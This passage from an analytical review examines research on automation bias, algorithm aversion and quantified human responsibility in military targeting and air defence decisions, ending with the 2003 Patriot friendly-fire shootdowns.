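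Researchers expected a trade-off that they call the lumberjack effect. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but do more damage to performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains the name with the phrase "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

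Few of the 18 studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by result, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship. They then averaged the correlations across studies.

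| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly missed significance. Because the correlations use ranks, they show how consistently a measure changed but not by how much.

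The effect appeared to be stronger in six studies whose conditions ranged from automating information analysis to automating the choice of action. In these studies, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. These results would support a sharp distinction between telling operators what is happening and telling them what to do. But only two of the six studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is based on little data.

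In this meta-analysis, a breakdown means that the automation stopped and the operator had to do the task by hand. An operator whose console goes blank knows that something has failed, while one who receives a wrong recommendation may see a screen that looks normal. The researchers treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so it contributed to the −0.29 and not to the −0.34. For air defence operators who receive a wrong target recommendation, the experiments that tested wrong advice directly are better evidence than the pooled figure for breakdowns.

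### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms and other complex workplaces, doubt that the lumberjack effect is much use to the designers of such workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 studies used non-student participants. They argue that the pooled result may hold for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that the evidence from complex work is weak.

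The four studies had mixed results. In one, military personnel routed drones, which was not their speciality, and performed worse at higher degrees of automation even while the automation was working. Another tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task and found no relationship between the degree of automation and either performance or situation awareness. A study of air traffic controllers found no relationship on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. In the fourth, the icing study, airline pilots performed better as automation increased.

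However, the meta-analysis included only the icing study's results for performance while the automation worked. This comparison therefore omits the pilots' results with inaccurate information, which matter most for recommendations. Those pilots were professionals in their own field, yet with wrong advice they performed worse than pilots with no aid.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system, and the researchers compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did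 not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the simulated failure was a valve that did not close, while the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the aid itself, when it disappears or suggests a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues find it plausible that better automation would help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

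They also objected that the study measured situation awareness by asking crews how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In their own ratings, the crews reported more problems with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which suggests the lumberjack effect. The study had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance.

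In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and continued to warn designers that there was little evidence for the effect in complex work. They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In several airline accidents, for example, the automation did what its designers intended but acted on false data from a sensor.

That argument applies well to air defence, where a recommendation can be wrong because a radar track or transponder reply is wrong. The nuclear crews, however, were in a similar position to an air defence team facing an unusual attack with a working decision aid, so the experiment did not test bad recommendations. Their results give reason to doubt that automation always dulls professionals' awareness, but they do not show what the same crews would have done if the procedure system had recommended the wrong step. Wickens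 and colleagues themselves accept that the effect's application to real workplaces "remains an open issue".

### Advice about whom to shoot

Several recent studies ask people to make simulated decisions about the use of force. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

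After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the participant answered, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Some participants read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training, and others read that the testing and training were still under way. The researchers decided at random whether each suggestion was right.

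An adviser that only identifies an aircraft leaves the decision to shoot at level 1. In practice, though, identifying an aircraft as hostile can largely determine the response, so the results still matter for decisions about force.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They measured AI background mainly by how much people had heard about AI and used it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions on a knowledge quiz correctly, so those rated highest were mostly people familiar with AI, few of whom had shown technical knowledge of it.

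Participants were much more easily swayed in a study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of two experiments, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

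The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Having the robot in the room made no difference. In the second experiment, with virtual robots of varying human likeness, participants again changed their answers in most cases when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

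Participants kept some of their own judgement. The published percentages imply that, when the robot disagreed, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. They also held on more often to answers they had felt confident about. Giving way was reasonable, because someone who expects to be right 72% of the time should follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and participants had no feedback that would have shown them the robot was guessing. Their mistake was to assume that it was competent. Those who rated it more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

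In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

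Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

Even the higher of these rates is far below the 53% in the drone experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that participants in the aircraft task could check the advice, for example by comparing a wing tip with the guide. In the drone task the symbol had gone, so participants could check the robot's advice only against an uncertain memory. An operator who has a veto but no independent information about the target is closer to the position of the drone participants.

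Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated than the public's, meaning closer to what the system deserves. As further evidence, they report that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

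The reason for the difference between the groups is less clear. Kahn and colleagues point to military education, including training with AI, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted errors in their statistical model. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing between two answers would produce. A person who is guessing has more reason to take advice. The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common.

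### Algorithm aversion

People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which they reject a computer's advice in favour of their own judgement even when there is evidence that the computer is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system.

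When an aid is very accurate, rejecting its correct recommendations can cause more mistakes than following its wrong ones. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 recommendations and 990 are right. An operator who follows half of the ten wrong ones makes five mistakes. An operator who rejects 5% of the right ones, and chooses something worse each time, makes about 50. Training that only teaches people to distrust the computer could therefore increase mistakes overall, although a single mistaken launch may matter more than many missed opportunities.

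Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less aversion than the public, but found almost no difference. They classified 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from following wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The size of these figures is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with advice before any exclusions, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers therefore appear to have removed very few trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If the analysis still includes those trials, it counts a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer as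 having rejected correct advice. The true rate of aversion could then be much lower than 44%.

Even a correct count would not show why people kept their answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may distrust the AI or feel sure of their own first answer. Designers would need to know which, because an operator who distrusts the system may need evidence of its reliability, while an overconfident one may need feedback on their own mistakes.

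A further study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people may respond to advice in much the same way whether it comes from a machine or a person. The study involved 62 US military cadets during a three-month course. In a realistic command-and-control exercise, 41 cadets had a robot assistant and 21 had a human one for tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, the cadets used a five-point scale to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a hypothetical war.

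The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

This result does not measure automation bias, because the dilemma had no right answer. Every cadet also received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. But the same people moved easily in both directions, which is a concern for any system that recommends one option at a time. Tossell and colleagues suggest showing the competing values together, so that the person sees the trade-off before deciding.

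### What survey tasks cannot show about combat

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model how armed forces identify targets. They wanted participants to feel that the stakes were high, and reminded them that children could die. But nobody in these studies could kill anyone or be killed, and nobody had to explain a decision to a commander afterwards. Fear and fatigue might make a real crew rely more on the computer, while responsibility for a death might make them check it more carefully. The experiments do not show which influence would be stronger.

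The advice was also wrong far more often than it would be in a system an armed force would use. In the aircraft and drone tasks, it was no better than chance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. People also tend to be worst at noticing the first failure, and most experiments include several failures in one session. A crew that has seen hundreds of correct recommendations might therefore be more likely to accept a wrong one than a student who sees ten suggestions in a few minutes.

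On the other hand, an air defence operator may be able to telephone another unit, ask a colleague to look at the track, or wait for another radar sweep, while participants in the surveys worked alone with one picture and one adviser. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Their results therefore do not cover an operator who misses an attack because the computer gives no warning.

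Cadets are closer to the people who will use these systems than most research participants are, but they are still students. Those at West Point volunteered for the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. It took a median of 12 minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who may have learned from years of use to trust or distrust particular machines.

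Standing orders could matter as much as any of these personal differences. If a unit's procedures require operators to accept recommendations unless they have a specific reason to object, an operator who approves a wrong target may only be following instructions. Kahn and colleagues attribute such an error to the organisation that wrote the procedure, and suggest testing it with whole teams in a laboratory.

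## Measuring how much of the decision remains human

A level of automation does not show how much the operator's decisions affect the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They started from the four functions in the 2000 paper, and their measure is the share of a system's behaviour that comes from the human alone. It runs from 0, when the automation determines everything, to 1, when the automation has no influence on the outcome.

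They call this share causal responsibility. It differs from role responsibility, which covers the duties an organisation assigns to a person and holds that person accountable for.

### Entropy and the formula

The model uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody can be surprised by it. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes in between, at 0.47 bits. The formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

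H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that detects objects and sorts them into targets and "noise", meaning objects that resemble targets but that nobody should fire at. Y is the computer's classification, X is the operator's decision to engage or abort, and Z is the outcome, engaged or not. Their general definition of the human share is

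Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. For the weapon this becomes much simpler, because the operator learns only the classification and the operator's decision fixes the outcome:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Some later papers by the same researchers misprint H(Y) as H(X) in the last numerator.

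Suppose the computer calls half of all objects targets, and the operator departs from its classification at random in 10% of cases. The operator still engages half of the objects, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the classification can predict the operator's decision 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore about 0.47. If the operator departs in only 1% of cases, the share falls to about 0.08, even though the formal level of automation is the same.

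The human share of the decision measures how poorly the computer's output predicts the human's decision. It differs from the rate of disagreement, since an operator who disagrees with the computer 10% of the time has a share of 47%. An operator who always did the opposite of what the computer advised would have a share of 0, as would one who always obeyed.

### The weapon example

In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, one object in five is a target. Compared with the right decision, failing to engage a target is one and a half times as bad as engaging something harmless. That weighting might suit a base under missile attack, but it would hardly suit airspace that airliners also use.

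The computer and the operator each get a reading of a different property of the object, such as its radar signature or its visible shape. The *sensitivity* of each is the distance between its average reading for targets and its average reading for noise, in standard deviations. If targets and noise were equally common and both kinds of mistake equally serious, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 would be right 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2 would be right 84% of the time.

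Take a computer with a sensitivity of 2 and an operator with a sensitivity of 1. With the paper's weighting, the computer should call an object a target only if its reading is at least 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from noise. It then recognises 69% of the targets and wrongly flags 7% of the other objects. When it calls something a target, the probability that it is one rises from 20% to 72%. A rational operator who knows this needs less evidence to engage, and needs much more when the computer has called the object noise. The formulas in the paper then give these results for 1,000 objects:

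| Computer's classification | Operator engages | Operator aborts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 178 | 15 | 193 |
| Noise | 7 | 800 | 807 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The operator's decisions have an entropy of 0.69 bits, of which 0.13 bits remain once the classification is known, so the human share is just under 20%. This share comes from 22 decisions in 1,000. They reduce engagements of harmless objects from the computer's 54 to 47, but cause about one target to be missed.

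Giving the operator a sensor as good as the computer's raises the human share to about 55%. Together they engage 162 of the 200 targets and only 35 harmless objects, while the computer alone engages 139 targets. A designer can therefore increase the human share by giving the operator better independent information.

A rule that required a minimum human share of the decision would be easiest to meet with a bad computer, because the share rises as the computer gets worse. Douer and Meyer found a human share of 40–60% when both detectors were equally good and 60–80% when both were equally poor. When the computer was more than three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was close to 0.

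The human share of the decision can rise when the operator and the designers disagree about values. If the operator needs far more or far less evidence than the designers assumed, perhaps because he or she is more worried about hitting civilians, the computer's advice fits the operator's aims badly. In one comparison with a much more sensitive computer, this mismatch raised the human share from under 10% to 40–50%.

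### Why approval and veto score the same

Douer and Meyer calculated the same human share for a weapon that needs the operator's approval to fire (level 5) and one that fires unless the operator vetoes it (level 6). In their model, the operator at either level sees the classification, combines it with his or her own information and makes a decision that always prevails. The levels differ only in whether engaging or aborting requires a button press, so X and Y have the same probabilities and the formula gives the same result.

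The model leaves out time, so this result holds only if the operator always has time to decide. Suppose the operator with the poorer sensor runs out of time in half of the cases where the computer has called a target. If the operator has a veto, the missiles in those cases launch, and the human share drops from just under 20% to about 15%. If the operator's approval is required, they don't launch, and the share rises to about 55%.

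The overloaded operator engages about 71 targets and the operator with the better sensor helps engage 162, yet both get the same score. The formula counts any departure from the computer's classification as a human contribution, whether it comes from judgement, a random guess or a distraction.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

The calculations above assume a perfectly rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments on how people behave in a mock quality-control task. Participants saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly shorter ones (intact items) or mostly longer ones (defective items, 40% of the total). A red or green square showed the aid's classification. Participants gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and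 lost two for accepting a defective one.

The first experiment had 60 students. The researchers set the overlap between the two groups of rectangles so that half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 (poor) and half had 2.3 (good). Each student did 100 trials with a poor aid and 100 with a good one, and only the second 50 with each aid counted toward the results. In the second experiment, 30 students with poor sensitivity used two good aids. One gave missed defects and false alarms the same relative weight as the students' scoring did. The other had such a low threshold for reporting a defect that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

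The measured share comes from applying the formula to participants' actual choices. Participants reported felt responsibility by rating, on a seven-point scale, how much they, rather than the aid, had contributed.

| Student's ability | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
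| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good but over-eager | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the theoretical share correlated with the measured share at 0.98, and the measured share correlated with felt responsibility at 0.94. The model therefore predicted well which arrangements would leave people with more of the decision. It was much less accurate about the amount when a poor judge had a good aid, where the students kept almost four times the share they should have. This case is the closest of the six to an operator supervising an advanced weapon.

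In the first experiment, the students and the good aid had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by copying the coloured square. This underuse of the aid is an example of algorithm aversion. The students overestimated their own ability even though they received immediate feedback after every trial.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) then put 60 students in pairs, with one doing the task and the other watching from behind. All those doing the task had poor sensitivity. Their measured shares were 81% with the poor aid and 49% with the good one, close to the earlier results. They rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so they adjusted less for the quality of the aid.

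### Formal authority and causal share

Authority is permission to act, which an organisation grants in advance. Causal share depends on how much difference the person makes when using that authority. An operator may have a duty without the authority to carry it out, which is called a responsibility–authority double bind. Douer and Meyer point out that an operator with full authority can have almost no causal share if the computer is so much better informed that there is rarely a good reason to overrule it.

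*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case in an Israeli cheese factory. An alert signals to the control room that a milk container is empty, and the operator then decides whether to start flushing it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty, but 99.975% of alerts are true. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost time. Even an operator who thinks the container is full should expect to lose about 11 shekels by flushing and almost 750 by checking. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, which makes the human share of the decision zero.

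Douer and colleagues described to five people at the factory an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the managers and a production worker judged similarly. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They treat the five answers as anecdotal.

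The supervisor in the story had a point, though, having filled that container half an hour earlier. A full container lasts about four hours, so a quick call would have shown that the alert was false. The calculation included only two actions, flushing or climbing, and used the average reliability of all alerts. A share of zero may be right for the policy but leave out what a careful person could have done that morning.

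Douer and Meyer conclude from their weapon model that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They offer the share as a measure of meaningful human control, the idea that people should have more than nominal control over weapons. But the formula can give the same low share to an operator who has no independent information and to one who checked carefully and found that an excellent computer was almost always right. In their paper on the experiments, they write that they do not "prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving humans.

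### Single events, missing options and blame

The share is an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the operator's behaviour stays stable, without learning or fatigue. Investigators of a single missile launch cannot calculate it, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One compares how much the human's own information and the computer's information contributed to an ideal estimate of the situation. The other scores, from 0 to 1, how reasonable the chosen action was given everything the person knew.

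In one example, a computer alert on its own would mean a 72% chance that a signal is present, while the operator's observation on its own would put the chance at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The operator's information has a 79% share in that estimate. Rejecting the alert scores 1 for reasonableness, even though a signal was present.

This is the closest the researchers come to addressing the problem of random disagreement, because an operator who overrules good evidence on a whim would now score near 0 for reasonableness. However, the score depends on the units used for costs and benefits. In one decision, the slightly worse action scored 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten would reduce that to about 9%, even though the choice would be the same.

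Neither the human share nor the later measures reveal options that the computer never shows. Suppose an air defence console hides three of six possible responses, and the operator chooses freely among the other three. If the console always hides the same three, knowing its output doesn't help predict the choice, so the human share is 100%. If it hides a different three each time, the output does help predict the choice, and the share is about 61%, even though the operator still has three options.

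Feelings of responsibility may not reveal the loss either. In the delivery-drone experiment with greyed-out buttons, participants also reported how responsible they felt after the final crash. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report that people with one working button felt less responsible than everyone else, but they found no significant differences among those with two, four or six. They warn that designers could add "pseudo-choices" that make people feel responsible without giving them a real alternative.

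Another measure directly counts the options a person loses. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) developed it for traffic in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path leaves fewer ways to walk on without a collision, and the measure is the proportion of the pedestrian's feasible actions that the robot removed, compared with what it would normally be expected to do. By analogy, a console that hides three of an operator's six possible responses would score 0.5. But if hiding those three counts as normal, the score would be 0, so someone first has to decide which responses the operator is entitled to see.

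Blame also depends on what each party was expected to do. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) criticise other methods that assign more blame to whoever contributed more to an outcome. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designers of the hand-over mechanism responsible, even when the person would have made the same mistake. They argue that the AI should have asked the person. A court could likewise blame an operator who skipped a required check, even if the operator's causal share was tiny, or a commander who deployed a weapon without testing it but did not operate it.

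## Approval, veto and automatic firing

If the operator doesn't respond, the attack goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the two levels the same score only if the operator always responds in time, but operators are sometimes busy, confused or out of contact.

An operator may also be silent because they are still checking, for example by phoning a neighbouring unit to find out whose aircraft is on the screen. At level 5, the missile is held until the operator approves the launch. At level 6, it launches unless the operator vetoes it in time, so an operator who is still checking must either cancel a launch that may turn out to be necessary or let it happen without knowing whose aircraft it is.

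Which arrangement is better for the unanswered cases depends on how often the computer is right in them and on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the share of unanswered alerts that concern a real attacker, M the cost of letting an attacker through, and F the cost of shooting at something else. Each unanswered alert then costs pM on average under approval and (1 − p)F under veto, so approval is better whenever

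p < F / (F + M)

If shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting an attacker through, approval is better unless more than 80% of the unanswered alerts are genuine. Few friendly objects fly like a ballistic missile, so nearly all of those alerts may be genuine, and a veto may be the safer choice. Very few alerts could be genuine when an aircraft's only suspicious feature is a silent transponder, and one battery may face both kinds of alert on the same night.

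The number of simultaneous alerts also matters. In the air base example, the level 6 countdown lasted 15 seconds. If ten aircraft triggered countdowns at once, the operator would have an average of 1.5 seconds for each. At level 5, the same ten alerts would wait for approval, and some attackers might get through before the operator reached them.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the difference between levels 5 and 6 can disappear in practice, because when an air defence system works at machine speed, a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. A person with a few seconds and no other information may indeed add very little to the decision at either level. But the default still differs, so if the operator's console freezes, a level 5 battery holds its fire while a level 6 battery fires.

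### Firing first and reporting afterwards

At level 7 the computer fires and then tells the operator. The report usually comes too late to affect that shot, but some weapons let the operator intervene after launch. A diagram in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows that the operator of the American Patriot air defence system can abort a missile in flight. If the target is distant, an immediate report of the launch could therefore still give the operator time to save it. Table I has no row for a veto after the action has begun.

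At levels 8 to 10, as at level 7, the computer decides to fire, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the operator. At level 7, a crew that learns of a launch at a false radar track can switch the system off before the next shot. At levels 8 and 9 the crew might never learn of the launch, and at level 10 the computer would ignore an attempt to stop it.

The need for speed can justify moving from level 6 to level 7, because waiting for a veto takes time. It can't justify going beyond level 7, because the computer can send the operator a report while the missile is flying, so leaving the operator uninformed saves no time.

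### A ceiling for high-risk decisions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens asked designers to adjust a proposed level of automation first against primary criteria, which concern the operator, and then against secondary ones. The first primary criterion is mental workload, which automation should keep manageable but can increase if it is awkward to start or needs a lot of typing. The other three are reduced situation awareness, complacency and skill loss, which Kaber and Endsley also describe in operators who are out of the loop. Complacency is a particular danger when automation is very reliable but imperfect, because operators may stop checking it and miss the rare failure.

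The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong decision or action would cause. Parasuraman and colleagues treated risk as the harm from an error multiplied by its probability, so a rare mistake can still make a decision high-risk if it kills people. The procedure sets an upper bound on the level of automation, and a designer may choose a lower level.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used air traffic control as an example. They accepted a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided that it was reliable, and high levels of decision automation where little was at stake. For risky decisions, they would go no higher than level 4, at which the computer suggests an option but doesn't carry it out. If designers went higher anyway, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to leave part of the action to the operator. A deliberate manual step gives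 the operator a last chance to notice that the decision is wrong.

Parasuraman and colleagues made an exception for emergencies that happen too fast for people to respond. When certain serious faults occur in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core without anyone's permission. A person would need time to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide and act, and might at first be too surprised to do anything. The burden of proof is on designers, who should show that their system will not cause the complacency and loss of awareness and skill that the primary criteria are meant to identify.

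An incoming missile fits this exception because people may have too little time to respond, but a false alarm can do more harm than it would at a reactor. A reactor that shuts down needlessly stops producing electricity for a while, while an air-defense battery that fires needlessly may kill a friendly crew. A designer who uses the reactor example to justify automatic firing therefore has to show both that people are too slow and that the computer's mistakes would be rare or harmless enough to accept.

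In 2002, German researchers who considered the levels for naval air defence set a higher limit. They accepted levels 2 to 6 for normal operation and level 7 only as a last-chance defence, when a missile is about to hit the ship. They ruled out levels 8 to 10.

The German researchers' normal range goes two levels above the limit for risky air traffic decisions. This is probably because an air traffic controller who hesitates over a suggestion can usually give the aircraft another safe instruction, while a warship may sink if its crew hesitates. Their recommendation for level 7 is close to the exception in the 2000 paper. By excluding levels 8 to 10, they ensured that the crew would be informed even when there was no time to consult it.

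Even so, a ceiling of level 6 for normal operation is high if friendly and civilian aircraft share the sky with attackers. The American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 show the risk of operating at that level, and also how hard it can be to determine afterwards which level was in use.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. Mary Cummings, who had worked on the Tactical Tomahawk display, placed the Patriot at level 6 and said its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The official inquiries and Hawley's account support only part of that description.

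John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working with the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes for the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises it, which is level 5. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which is level 6. The Patriot's level therefore depends on which mode the crew has selected.

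The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to work at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where little else could be mistaken for a warhead and nobody would worry much about false alarms. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its algorithms handled unusual or ambiguous cases poorly, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it.

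That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage the details. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automatic operation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

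According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a missile battery's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer. The battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide, launched a missile in self-defence.

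This happened at 23:48 on 22 March by the inquiry's clock, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, also told Parliament it happened on 22 March. Bode and Watts mistakenly give 24 March.

The ministry wrote that the crew decided and then launched, which suggests level 5. But it does not name the mode, and Hawley blames both losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, which suggests level 6. Cummings's ten seconds are also hard to reconcile with the inquiry's one minute. She may have been describing the automatic mode in general, or the much faster engagements against ballistic missiles.

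The RAF inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Delay would therefore probably have saved the two men on board at level 5, where the system needs approval to fire, but at level 6 it would have killed them if the time for a veto had run out before the computer reclassified the track.

If the crew did have to approve the launch, approval failed as a safeguard for several reasons given in the inquiry. According to the Ministry of Defence, training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The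 battery also lacked a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the lack of direct links to headquarters, not the level of automation. Without those links, the crew had no wider picture of the airspace, and almost everything they could check came from the system that had made the mistake. As in the drone experiment, people with no independent information had little basis for refusing.

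DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American investigation's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew destroyed a friendly aircraft while following them, so better compliance would not have prevented the loss.

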